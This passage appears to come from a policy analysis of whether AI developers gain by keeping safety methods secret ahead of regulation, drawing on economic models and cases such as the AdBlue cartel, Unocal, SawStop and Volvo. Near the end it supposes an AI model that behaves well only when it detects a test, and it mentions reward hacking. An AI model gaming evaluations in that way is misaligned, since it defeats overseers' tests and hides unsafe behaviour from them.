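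These companies reveal or conceal evidence about a product's dangers, not methods of making products safer. An AI developer could similarly publicize the risks of an older kind of model that competitors now offer cheaply. That disclosure might be useful to the public, but it would not help anyone build a safer model.

### Adding expected rules to the sum

Expected rules can be added to the earlier calculation, in which a firm compares the profit from having a method to itself with the reputation and reduced risk it would gain by publishing. Let *p* be the probability of a rule that the method would help a firm to satisfy. Let *g* be the extra monthly profit while only this firm complies, and *n* the number of months that lasts. Withholding now pays if

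*e* × *m* + *p* × *g* × *n* > *R* + *L* × *d*

In the earlier example, secrecy was worth $30 million and publication $40 million, so the firm published. Suppose there is also a 30% chance of a rule, and that being the only firm able to comply would bring in $50 million a month for four months. This adds an expected $60 million to the value of secrecy, so the firm keeps the method to itself.

If the firm would be alone for only half a month, the rule adds only $7.5 million to the value of secrecy, and the firm again chooses to publish. But the firm may also worry that publishing would lead the regulator to tighten the standard. If it expects a tighter standard to cost it $10 million, avoiding that cost is enough to make it withhold the method.

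| Situation | Value of withholding | Value of publishing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule expected | $30 million | $40 million | Publish |
| 30% chance of a rule, four months alone | $90 million | $40 million | Withhold |
| 30% chance of a rule, half a month alone | $37.5 million | $40 million | Publish |
| As above, with a $10 million ratchet cost | $47.5 million | $40 million | Withhold |

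These numbers are invented, but they show how little it can take to change the decision. Ignoring the ratchet cost, a firm that expects to be alone for four months will withhold the method if it puts the chance of a rule above 5%. A firm that puts the chance at 30% will withhold it if it expects to be alone for more than about 20 days.

Timing is probably the hardest condition to meet. A firm that has a method to itself for six months gets four months as the only compliant firm if the rule takes effect in two months, but none if it takes effect in a year, because rivals will have found their own method by then. Legislation often takes longer than a year, and governments commonly give companies time to prepare. Lutz and colleagues dislike long delays because these let a leading firm influence the standard, but long delays also make it less profitable to keep a method secret in the hope of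 being the only firm ready. The motive for secrecy is strongest for methods that rivals would need years to rediscover, and for rules that a government might bring in quickly after an accident.

A large *g* also tends to go with a small *p*. Being the only compliant firm is most profitable when the rule shuts everyone else out of the market, but a regulator may be unwilling to let that happen. Puller notes that the US Department of Energy, when setting an efficiency standard for refrigerators, worried that requiring a level only the more efficient firm had reached could cause antitrust problems. A regulator might delay an AI rule for the same reason, or give the other developers longer to comply. A firm that multiplied monopoly profit by the probability of an ordinary rule would therefore overestimate the value of secrecy.

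### Announcing the result but not the method

A firm that hopes to profit from being the only one able to comply with a new rule may prevent that rule by keeping its safety method completely secret, because regulators are unlikely to require something they think is impossible. Publishing the method would show that the rule is feasible, but would also let rivals comply. The firm can avoid both problems by reporting that the method works without saying how.

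Suppose regulators are 10% likely to adopt the rule if they think nobody can meet it and 30% likely if they know that somebody can. The rule would take effect in two months, the ratchet cost is $10 million, and an announcement without the method earns $12 million in reputation, as before. The firm's three options are then worth:

| What the firm does | Calculation, in $ million | Value |
|---|---|---|
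| Stays silent | 30 + (0.1 × 50 × 4) | $50 million |
| Announces the result only | 30 + (0.3 × 50 × 4) + 12 − 10 | $92 million |
| Publishes the method | 40 − 10 | $30 million |

Announcing the result is easily the best option if the firm keeps its six-month lead, but the announcement could spur rivals to find the method sooner. If it cut the lead to four months, the firm would be the sole compliant company for two months, and the value of announcing would fall to $52 million, barely more than the value of staying silent. If it cut the lead to three months, staying silent would be better.

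Talking to regulators in private doesn't fully remove the risk that competitors will learn a firm's methods. Park (2022), in *Caring but sharing unintentionally*, studied lobbying by public American companies from 1999 to 2013, along with regulatory changes and about 16,000 of the companies' patents. Park used software that compares texts to measure whether technical knowledge had leaked to competitors. The results suggest that the rule changes firms lobby for can help their inventions spread, but competitors may also take technical knowledge that only a few firms had. A developer with an unusual safety method therefore has a reason to tell officials as little as possible about how it works.

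Regulators have good reason to distrust a claim they can't check. Hart argues that they need a sophisticated understanding of an industry to verify what it tells them. A developer might satisfy regulators by letting a government institute test its model, which would show how well the safeguards work without revealing how the developer built them. Such testing would make the public safer if it led to a good standard, but it wouldn't help other developers meet that standard.

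### How the kind of rule changes the answer

A performance standard sets a result, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model must refuse, and lets each company decide how to achieve it. This suits a developer with a secret safety method, because it can prove compliance without revealing the method. If the standard is fixed, the developer also doesn't have to worry that regulators will raise it after seeing that the developer can do better.

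Standards that get tighter over time need not discourage disclosure either. Hart finds that firms are more likely to innovate when they expect rules to become steadily stricter and have time to adapt. If a government publishes the schedule in advance and doesn't change it in response to what any one firm achieves, firms lose nothing by revealing improvements. But if regulators base the next standard on the best performance they have seen, firms have a reason to keep their best work secret. Japan's Top Runner programme for energy efficiency, for example, turns the best product on the market into a target for other manufacturers.

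A duty to use the best available technique has a stronger effect, because a published method may become compulsory for everyone, including its inventor. A developer with an effective but expensive safeguard would have a strong reason to hide it. One that already uses a cheap and effective method might want the rule to name it, particularly if it has a patent and can charge others to use the method. A trade secret is less useful for this purpose, since a regulator can hardly require companies to use a technique that it can't describe. Once every company must use the method and knows how, the inventor is no longer the only one that complies. Hart adds that such rules have sometimes discouraged firms from looking for anything better, because they all face the same costs and can pass them on.

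The effect of a duty to disclose safety methods depends largely on what the law covers. A company can satisfy a duty to report test results without publishing any techniques. A duty to publish the techniques would reduce the value of secrecy, and a developer that expected one would have little reason to save a method for later. However, in *On closed-door AI safety research*, richbc points out that companies might respond by describing safety research as capabilities research, or by doing less safety research. Relabelling would be easy for work such as curing reward hacking, which is both. richbc suggests that independent third parties could decide what companies must publish, but is unsure what the conditions should be.

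Liability makes companies pay for harm after it happens. Where a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, a published method can become evidence of what a careful developer would have done. An inventor that uses the method can therefore benefit from publishing it, because publication raises the legal risk for rivals that don't use it. If the inventor doesn't use the method itself, publication helps anyone who later sues it. Secrecy may not protect such a company for long, since a court can order it to hand over internal documents, and any showing that it knew of a safer method and rejected it would badly damage its defence. Where a company must pay for harm however careful it was, it has a reason to use good methods but little reason to share them, because there is no standard of care for a published method to change.

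Puller also considered taxes on pollution, which reverse both strategic effects. Better technology leads the regulator to lower the tax instead of tightening a standard. The lower tax rewards the innovator but also reduces its rivals' costs. A regulator's response to a new method can therefore encourage or discourage research, depending on the policy instrument.

### Who has to comply

The effect of a rule also depends on which companies it applies to. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The government first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies next agree how to divide the revenue, then the developer invests in safety, and then the second company decides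 how much more to add. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

In their main example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the developer and the second company divide the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and earns a profit of about 0.19. If the government then requires a level of 0.49, but only from the second company, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the second company must make up the difference or leave the market. The product's safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to about 0.25, and the second company's profit falls almost to zero.

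Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that, with costs of this form, some weak standard will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A standard can't backfire if it is at or above the level the companies would have reached without it. Backfiring can also happen when companies choose performance as well as safety. In an illustration with one developer and three companies adapting its model, a standard that applied only to those three companies made two of their products less safe.

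Well-chosen rules for both companies can increase both their profits and the product's safety. In the same example, a standard of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product doubles the level of safety and raises each company's profit to 0.25. The companies can't get there by agreement alone. Once the developer had done its part, the second company would save money by adding less safety than it had promised, so the developer can believe the promise only if the law enforces it.

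This is another model of investment, and neither company in it has a secret to keep. It does suggest that a weak rule aimed only at the businesses that use AI models could leave developers with fewer safety methods to publish or withhold. It also offers a more innocent explanation than Perlman's for why developers ask for regulation. They may want a guarantee that their business partners will do their share, rather than rules that get rid of cheap competition. A developer's support for a strict law is therefore weak evidence that it is trying to raise its rivals' costs.

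### Testing the first-mover argument

According to richbc, developers that hope to gain from a new law can keep their methods secret for now, because nobody is yet pressing them to show that they lead on safety.

The prospect of a law is a good reason to withhold a method only if the law arrives before rivals find the method themselves. The law must also require something that the method provides and that rivals can't achieve another way, and the government must enforce it even though most of the industry can't comply. These conditions could all be met, but probably not often. For example, there are many ways to build a filter, so a rival that didn't know one design could use another.

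The argument seems more convincing for a company's safety expertise as a whole than for a single method. A developer with a large team, years of test data and many small techniques might stay ahead of its rivals long enough to benefit from a new law. But if its advantage depends on the combination, publishing one method would reduce that advantage very little. The argument could then explain a general preference for secrecy, but it would be a poor reason to withhold any one paper.

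One possible defence of this kind of secrecy is that if only the safest developer can comply with the law, the others will have to stop selling their models, which might be good for everyone. richbc disagreed, arguing that it would be "still strictly safer" for all developers to be able to use the same methods. Otherwise, less careful developers could operate without them until the law came into force, which might never happen. In the worked example, the law has a 30% probability, so the public would go without the method for the whole lead time, with a 70% chance that no law followed.

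A stronger objection to richbc's reply is that developers may not use the methods available to them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that developers can ignore safety research when there is no regulation. Publishing a method could then make matters worse, because cautious developers would adopt it and slow down, letting reckless ones pull ahead. richbc had accepted that some developers wouldn't use every method, but not that this might leave the world less safe.

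This objection applies only to methods that slow a developer down. Even a reckless company would want to fix reward hacking, although the fix might also help it build dangerous models sooner. A developer that invents a method that slows development falls behind by using it, whether or not it publishes the method. Publication makes the problem worse only if the harm from slowing other cautious developers outweighs the reduction in danger from their models. richbc's word "strictly" is therefore too strong, but the reply holds for methods that are cheap to use and barely slow development.

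## What did firms in other industries do with safety methods when rules were coming?

Firms in older industries have faced the same incentives, and lawsuits and investigations have made some of their decisions public. The best-known cases are not a representative sample, so they are better evidence of how a motive works than of how common it is. The public usually learns that a firm withheld a method only if somebody sues, whereas firms that share their methods have good reason to advertise it. Many of the lawsuits also ended in settlements, so an accusation can become famous without a court ruling on whether it was true.

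### Agreements not to get ahead

By the early 1950s scientists had linked the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust, and California was moving towards regulating it. In response, the American carmakers ran a joint research programme through their trade association, and from 1955 they shared their pollution-control patents with each other royalty-free.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the association and the four largest carmakers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the suit accused them of jointly "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since 1953. The government had previously encouraged the companies to cooperate on these devices.

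Much of the suit concerned a simple device called positive crankcase ventilation. Some gas leaks past an engine's pistons into the crankcase below. Older cars vented this gas into the air, but the device sends it back into the engine, which burns it. The technique was already known. *Science, Skullduggery, and Bad Faith*, an article on the car history site Ate Up With Motor, says that engineers had used it since the 1910s to reduce engine wear. The industry began fitting the device voluntarily in 1961, hoping to head off California's exhaust standards. When that failed, the companies fought attempts to make it compulsory, though they had called it a cheap answer to smog.

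For this device, the dispute was about when the companies would use a known method. The government also alleged something broader and closer to withholding, that the companies had conspired to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from outsiders. One inventor, William Sturtz, asked to join the case so that the court could make the carmakers buy his smog device.

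No court decided whether the charge was true. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months and indicted nobody. The companies settled the civil suit through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial, and refused to admit liability. Judge Curtis, who approved the decree in October 1969, wrote in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that it gave the government substantially everything it could have won at trial. He added that the government's case rested on a "novel and unadjudicated theory" and that knowledgeable people disagreed about who would have won. Twenty-two states, along with various localities and individuals, brought their own suits over the alleged sixteen-year conspiracy. An appeals court dismissed them, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

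In this case, the carmakers allegedly suppressed research by agreeing to share its results. A carmaker that must hand every improvement to its competitors can't use one to get ahead of them, so it has little reason to pay for the research. Puller calculated this effect for pollution control and found that firms stopped doing research altogether once 80% of their technology spilled over to each other. The carmakers' arrangement may also have had an innocent purpose, since pooling patents avoids lawsuits and duplicated work. But when all the main competitors agree to share their methods, they can end up developing fewer of them.

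According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the original decree forbade the four companies to exchange confidential information about emission controls or to present a united front to regulators. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) was more permissive. It allowed joint research, as long as the companies did not agree to delay installing devices. They could also send regulators a joint statement, but they could not agree to give up sending individual ones. If all the companies in an industry make only joint statements, a regulator can't learn from one of them that the others are exaggerating how hard it is to comply.

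The 1982 judgment also required each company to license the patents it had shared under the 1955 agreement, free of royalties, to anyone who asked. A company that agreed with another manufacturer to restrict publicity about its research had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement. The trade association had to give the Environmental Protection Agency a set of technical reports from 1968, including papers by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler on how to stop fuel vapour from escaping. Competitors had circulated these papers among themselves for more than a decade, but outsiders had not had the same right to see them.

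In 2021, more than fifty years after the American settlement, European regulators did find that carmakers had broken the law in a similar way. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Selective catalytic reduction removes them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Injecting more AdBlue generally cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

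The European limit on nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars fell from 0.5 grams per kilometre in 2000 to 0.08 in 2014 (Guo, Parlane and Ryan, 2025, *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry*). Carmakers knew the limits years in advance and had technology that could cut emissions below them.

BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged figures on how much AdBlue they assumed a car would use. These numbers largely determined how much a car could clean its exhaust. A letter in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) dates this conduct from June 2009 to October 2014. According to EUbusiness, the Commission found that the companies had removed their uncertainty about whether a competitor would try to do better than the legal limit, which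 it called "over-fulfilment". Euronews (2021) reported that the agreement eliminated the threat that one of them would clean exhaust better than the others.

The Commission fined the companies €875 million, of which BMW paid €372.8 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. All three companies accepted the settlement, but BMW disputed the Commission's view of its conduct. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW's spokesman, Rebstock, wrote that the talks were meant to help filling stations supply AdBlue, that the companies had discussed them openly with the oil industry, and that they had no influence on BMW's products. He said that BMW fitted tanks well above the agreed size, often two to a car, and that the Commission had recognized this. The Commission had originally made broader accusations, including that the companies jointly developed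 software to restrict AdBlue dosing and delayed introducing particle filters for petrol engines, but it dropped them after BMW replied.

BMW's defence is relevant to the agreement's effect, since a company that fits larger tanks than it promised is still competing to some extent. It is a weaker answer on the exchange of information, because a carmaker that knows its competitors' plans can decide how little cleaning it needs to offer, whether or not it goes a bit further.

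The findings also don't show why the companies did it. A larger tank takes up room and drivers dislike filling it, so the companies may simply have wanted to avoid an expensive competition over a feature customers didn't value. They may also have feared a ratchet effect, in which a carmaker that comfortably beat the limit would show regulators that they could set a lower one. That fear is normally weak when several firms have the same technology, because any one of them might reveal what it can do, but an agreement removes that risk.

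The Commission's competition department also listed joint work that it saw no reason to investigate further. The companies could standardize the nozzle for filling AdBlue tanks and develop a common software platform for dosing, because each remained free to make its own system work better. They could also prepare a common position on future emission laws, provided they did not use it to coordinate what they sold. The American decree was stricter about companies speaking to regulators together, but both authorities objected to agreements that kept a company from doing better than its rivals.

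### Patents and the rules written around them

Unocal, a Californian oil company, disclosed a useful method but allegedly hid what it would cost others to use it. Around 1990 its scientists tested how the properties of petrol affect car exhaust emissions. They found that emissions depended heavily on the fuel's boiling range, particularly the temperature at which half of it has evaporated. In 1991 Unocal showed its results to the California Air Resources Board, which was writing a standard for cleaner petrol. The board adopted a standard that November that limited this temperature and seven other properties. Refiners had until 1996 to comply.

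Unocal had applied for a patent in December 1990. At the time, the US government kept applications confidential until it granted the patent, which it did in 1994. Unocal announced the patent in January 1995, after other refiners had spent heavily rebuilding their plants to make the required fuel. Six of them challenged the patent in court and lost. A jury set the royalty at 5.75 cents per infringing gallon, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2000.

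In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission charged Unocal with deceiving the board. It alleged that Unocal had called its research "nonproprietary" while planning to collect royalties on it, and that if the board had known this, it would have written a different rule or negotiated over the price. The commission estimated that the patents could cost consumers more than $500 million a year. An administrative judge dismissed most of the case, partly because the law protects attempts to influence government, but the commission revived it in 2004. In a 2005 settlement, reached while Chevron was buying Unocal, Unocal agreed to stop enforcing the patents. Courts had found that the patent was valid and that rivals had infringed it, but no final decision established that Unocal had deceived anyone.

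If the charge was true, Unocal's conduct was a profitable way of raising rivals' costs. It had to tell the board enough to write the rule while concealing its patent claims until the refiners had committed themselves. A developer could do much the same by briefing officials on a new AI safeguard while a patent application was pending, so a regulator should ask who will own the method before writing a standard that depends on it.

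Patents played a more complicated part in the long dispute over table saws. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer trained in physics, invented a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin rather than wood. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and skin absorbs some of it. When the saw detects the drop, a spring pushes an aluminium block into the teeth, stopping the blade within about five milliseconds. Someone who touches the blade usually gets a nick instead of losing a finger.

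Gass and his partners, whose company became SawStop, first tried to license the brake to established toolmakers. Ryobi came close to signing, but none of the large manufacturers took a licence. They had reasons to hesitate, because the royalty would have started at 3% and could have risen to 8%, the brake made a cheap saw much more expensive, and a false alarm would ruin a blade. SawStop later alleged that the toolmakers had agreed among themselves in 2001 to refuse the technology, fearing that if one of them adopted it, injured customers would sue the rest for not doing so.

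An appeals court let part of this claim go ahead in 2015, but SawStop eventually lost because it had sued too late, so the courts never decided whether the toolmakers had made such an agreement. The fear of lawsuits was realistic. In 2010 a jury in Boston awarded $1.5 million to a flooring installer who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw, after hearing that a brake was available. richbc suggested the same fear as a reason for hiding an expensive safety method, but the toolmakers could not keep the brake secret because an outside inventor owned it and was showing it to everyone.

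SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004, a year after its founders petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to require the technology. The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The proposed performance standard limited the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a probe that imitated a finger approached the blade at one metre a second. Any technology could qualify in principle, but SawStop's patents covered the obvious ways of meeting the standard. Bosch introduced a saw that dropped the blade below the table instead of stopping it, but in 2017 SawStop persuaded the US International Trade Commission to bar the saw from import for infringing two patents.

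A mandate would therefore have forced competitors either to pay SawStop or to leave much of the market. Their trade body, the Power Tool Institute, argued that the rule would create a monopoly. In February 2024 SawStop offered to give the public one important patent, due to expire in 2033, but only if the rule took effect. The Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the condition was never met.

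SawStop's offer could have been both generous and self-interested. It would have removed a good objection to the rule, and SawStop would still have gained from the rule. Even with a free patent, competitors would have had to buy new parts and redesign their cheapest saws, which had no brake, while SawStop already had a factory making saws that complied. SawStop would have lost some exclusivity but faced less competition on price, and most of its early patents were expiring anyway.

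SawStop mainly withheld the right to use its safety brake. Other manufacturers understood for two decades how the brake worked but could not freely build it.

### Methods given away

Volvo also had a patent that a coming rule could have made very valuable, but it let other carmakers use the design without paying. The patent covered the three-point seat belt, which Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin designed in 1959. It has straps across the hips and chest that fasten at a single point beside the seat. Earlier belts often held only the hips, or put the buckle over the stomach, where it could injure the wearer. Volvo began fitting the new belt in 1959 and received an American patent in 1962.

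American federal rules required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, and Volvo's patent would have run until 1979. Volvo could therefore have tried to collect royalties for about eleven years in a market where every carmaker had to install belts of some kind. It chose not to, in clear contrast to Unocal.

Volvo has always said it shared its seat belt design to save lives, and there is no good reason to doubt that this was part of its motive. Sharing the design may also have cost the company less than it seems. Volvo could not have sold cars with the belt and kept the design secret, because anyone could examine it by sitting in the car. Many drivers at the time did not want belts at all, and a design that every manufacturer used would have seemed more normal than one found only in Volvos. Volvo also kept the credit, and safety became what the company was best known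 for. It made its money from cars, whereas SawStop's brake was the main reason to buy its saws.

*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) mentions the belt as a precedent for sharing and repeats the claim that it has saved millions of lives. Belts in general have certainly saved a very large number, but it is harder to say how many of those lives depended on Volvo's decision, because other manufacturers might have paid a modest royalty or designed around the patent.

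American nuclear operators shared their safety practices because an accident at one plant could close the others. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Control room staff misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the reactor core melted.

A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, recommended clearer instructions for operators, but the company had not sent them out by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described this failure at length. The warning stalled between departments for reasons that had little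 to do with competition, and richbc thinks similarly ordinary causes explain most unpublished AI safety research.

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of 1979, partly so that operators in Pennsylvania would hear about a fault in Ohio. Its members had two strong reasons to take part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stopped granting operating licences for a time after the Three Mile Island accident, so every owner could see that another company's mistake might delay its own plants. Most utilities also had their own sales territories, so a company could help another run its reactor better without losing customers to it.

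Expected regulation also encouraged operators to share safety methods. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put off writing its own rules on training and relied on the institute's programme instead. By sharing what it knew about training, the industry avoided binding rules for several years, until a court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required them and the commission issued them. The chance to avoid rules gave operators another reason to help each other, because one badly run plant would have weakened the case for leaving the industry alone.

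Nuclear operators shared safety information with each other but not with the public. The institute gave its incident reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that they stay confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold them. Operators were probably franker as a result, but people living near a plant and most independent researchers could not read the reports. Companies that share a great deal with competitors can still look secretive to outsiders, as AI developers do when they share information privately.

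### What self-driving car companies keep to themselves

Self-driving cars are the closest recent parallel to AI models. Both depend on machine learning and on examples of rare failures that are expensive to collect. In 2023, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organizations, for 50 to 90 minutes each, about why companies so rarely share data from crashes and near-crashes.

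Regulators already required some reporting, such as California's form for collisions involving self-driving cars. But official reports often contain little more than general facts such as the month, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt, and companies rarely volunteer more. Earlier researchers had attributed this mainly to practical obstacles such as privacy law, the volume of data and incompatible formats. The interviewees thought companies could overcome these obstacles. Companies already blurred faces, for example, and some interviewees regarded privacy as an excuse.

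They worried more about what the data would reveal. An engineer said one team looked for people lying on the ground, because a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist usually ends that way. A competitor that received the team's labelled recordings would learn this method as well as the facts of each crash. Data could also show how a company defined safety, how it organized its machine learning, which unreleased sensors it was testing and where its cars tended to fail. One interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people to label data.

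The study covers crash data rather than safety methods, but in these accounts the two are hard to separate, because finding the dangerous moments in a large amount of ordinary driving is much of the work of preventing them. An AI developer's collection of successful attacks on its own model would raise the same difficulty, since how the developer sorts them would show a competitor its approach to defence.

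All twelve saw the benefits of sharing. One thought it absurd that so many companies sent cars around the same streets of the San Francisco Bay Area to record the same things. But interviewees also described safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies an edge. "The data is the new gold," one said, because the first company to find a solution is the first to sell it. Another said that everybody thinks they have a unique advantage. They can't all be right, so some companies may be guarding methods their competitors already have. Such a company overestimates its lead time in the earlier sum, and its secret is worth very little.

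Twelve interviews can show that this attitude exists, and because the interviewees came from twelve different organizations, it is unlikely to be peculiar to one employer. The interviews can also show how people connect data with competitive advantage, which a survey with fixed answers might miss. But they can't show what share of companies think this way or how often this attitude determines their decisions. Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts and warn that people willing to talk may be more open than their coworkers. The sample was Western, one of the twelve was a professor, and three had academic ties. Most were researchers and engineers, who may know their company's policy better than they know why its executives adopted it.

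The study also did not compare companies before and after they expected a stricter rule. It supports the claim that competition discourages sharing, but provides little evidence on whether regulation does. Some interviewees were open to less direct forms of cooperation. Several would have been happier to share with universities, which could earn credit for a company without helping a rival much. One described training a common model on several companies' data without the data leaving each company.

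### Why the Pinto and the ignition switch are different

In the Ford Pinto and General Motors ignition switch cases, which are often cited as examples of companies hiding safety knowledge, the companies mainly hid faults in their own cars rather than safety methods. Ford altered the Pinto to meet a federal standard for fuel leaks in rear-end collisions that applied from the 1977 model year, but the earlier cars stayed on the road. In 1978, federal investigators made an initial finding that the earlier cars' fuel tanks were defective, and Ford recalled 1.5 million vehicles. At General Motors, an engineer approved a stronger ignition switch in 2006 but did not change its part number, so investigators comparing old and new cars could not easily see that the switch had changed. The company admitted in 2015 that it had failed to tell regulators about a deadly defect, and paid $900 million to settle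 the criminal case.

General Motors fixed the switch in new cars and concealed the change. Nobody else needed the new switch, and the secret was valuable only because it hid the fault in the old one, so General Motors was concealing a defect rather than withholding a safety method. The right remedy was a duty to report defects, which the United States already had. Such a duty would not have made Unocal mention its patent application or required the German carmakers to build bigger tanks.

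### What separates the cases

| Case | What happened to the method | What a court or regulator established | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US carmakers, 1953–69 | Allegedly delayed by agreement | Nothing; settled without admission | Avoid a contest and stricter rules |
| BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, 2009–14 | Firms agreed not to compete on better cleaning | Illegal collusion | Avoid a contest; perhaps the ratchet effect |
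| Unocal, 1990–2005 | Results shared, patent claims allegedly hidden | Patent valid; deception charge settled | Raise rivals' costs |
| SawStop, from 1999 | Published in patents, but rivals could not use it freely | Bosch infringed; boycott claim failed as too late | Earn from exclusivity; raise rivals' costs |
| Volvo, 1959 | Opened to all carmakers | No dispute | Reputation and public benefit |
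| US nuclear operators, from 1979 | Shared within the industry | Courts allowed confidential reports but required training rules | Shared loss from accidents; avoid rules |
| Self-driving car companies, 2023 | Crash data mostly kept private | No finding; twelve interviews | Competitive advantage |

How a firm made its money separates the two groups better than whether it had competitors or whether its method protected the buyer. Volvo had plenty of competitors, and both the seat belt and the saw brake protected the buyer. Volvo's customers were buying a car, and some would choose a Volvo even when other cars had the same belt. The nuclear operators could share even more easily because they hardly competed for customers. By sharing its brake, SawStop would have given away much of what made its saws worth their price, and the employees of self-driving car companies saw safety as what their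 companies were competing to achieve first.

Firms' incentives also depended on whom the harm affected. A reactor accident anywhere hurt every reactor owner, but one carmaker's dirty exhaust did not make drivers afraid of other carmakers' cars. Exhaust mainly harms people who didn't choose the car, so cleaner exhaust earned a carmaker little. Low commercial value removes one reason to keep a method secret, but it also gave carmakers a reason to agree that none of them would pursue cleaner exhaust. Rules that reward a firm for exceeding the minimum would have made such an agreement harder to keep.

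Like Volvo, AI developers sell a product, in their case models, rather than safety methods. They resemble the nuclear operators if a catastrophe at one company would lead to restrictions on all of them. But they compete far more directly than the nuclear operators did, and they are closer to the self-driving car companies where safety makes an AI agent worth buying.

Carmaking is an imperfect guide in two other ways. A carmaker can buy a rival's car and take it apart, so a firm that wants to keep a visible invention to itself needs a patent, and a group that wants nobody to get ahead needs an agreement. A safety method used in training is much harder to examine, because customers can question the finished model but can't see the training data or the failed experiments. An AI developer can therefore keep its lead just by saying nothing. But once the method is known, competitors may adopt it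 faster than a carmaker could, since they don't have to redesign a factory. Publishing a method can therefore do more good in AI than in carmaking, but the inventor can also lose its advantage sooner.

Carmakers could also compete, or agree not to compete, on things that can be measured. A regulator can measure nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre, and the German companies could coordinate on tank size. There is no comparable unit for how honest an AI model is, and a score for blocking dangerous requests depends on which requests the tester tries. Without an agreed measure, a regulator would struggle to tighten a standard in response to one developer's progress, which weakens the ratchet effect. Developers would also find it harder to police a secret agreement not to improve, although such an agreement would be harder for investigators to prove.

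Even a precise standard fails if companies can recognize the test. Volkswagen fitted about 480,000 cars in the United States with software that made them appear compliant during testing, a separate matter from the AdBlue agreement. Guo and colleagues modelled two carmakers that can either invest in cleaner technology or cheat in this way, and found that they invest less when they expect to cheat. Higher penalties can reduce investment further. They make a rival less likely to cheat if both firms fail to innovate, so each firm has less to lose from failing. An AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test could cause the same problem without anyone at the company intending it. Its developer would appear to have a working safety method and might see little reason to invent or borrow a better one.

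## Does rising public concern reward openness or delay?

A company that publishes a safety method while few people worry about AI gets little public credit for it. In *On closed-door AI safety research*, richbc suggests that companies may therefore hold important results until the public cares more, when publishing would do more for their reputation. Delay could also earn them more money if worried customers spend more on safety.

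richbc also records a counterargument. Companies build reputations slowly, so one that expects the public to care later should start publishing now. While it waits, a rival may publish the same result, or a better method may make it obsolete. richbc disagrees, though only weakly. Important research is more likely to go viral or reach the newspapers if people already care about the subject, and an old paper won't make a splash when opinion shifts. If the research is novel enough, rivals may still not have caught up by then.

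### When waiting pays

In the earlier worked example, publishing a method earned $20 million in reputation and hiring. Suppose that the company expects this credit to grow by a factor *k* if it waits a year. Let *q* be the probability that no rival publishes first, and assume that a company beaten to publication gets nothing. A company that publishes now may still get some of the later credit, because people will remember who did the work. Let *s* be the share of the extra credit that it would receive. Looking only at reputation, waiting pays if

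*q* × *k* > 1 + *s* × (*k* − 1)

If the credit would double and the public has no memory (*s* = 0), the company should wait when its chance of still being first is above 50%. If the public would give an early publisher half of the extra credit, that chance must be above 75%. If the public remembers perfectly, the company never gains by waiting.

Those conditions are hard for an ordinary improvement to meet. If there is a 10% chance each month that some rival will publish, the company has only a 28% chance of still being first after a year. At 5% a month the chance is 54%, which is enough only if the public remembers almost nothing. richbc's reply therefore works best when the method is very novel and the public is forgetful.

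Waiting also preserves any profit from exclusivity, which strengthens the case for delay. But a public that has come to care about AI safety may be angry that a company withheld a useful method for a year while people used less safe models. Former employees could reveal the delay, or readers could infer it if the paper's experiments used an old model. The company could avoid that risk by publishing now and advertising the work again when people are paying attention.

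### How concern has moved

Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The latest survey, conducted June 22–28, 2026, covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The previous survey, conducted June 9–15, 2025, covered 5,023 adults, according to MarketingProfs. The percentages below come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

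| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 |
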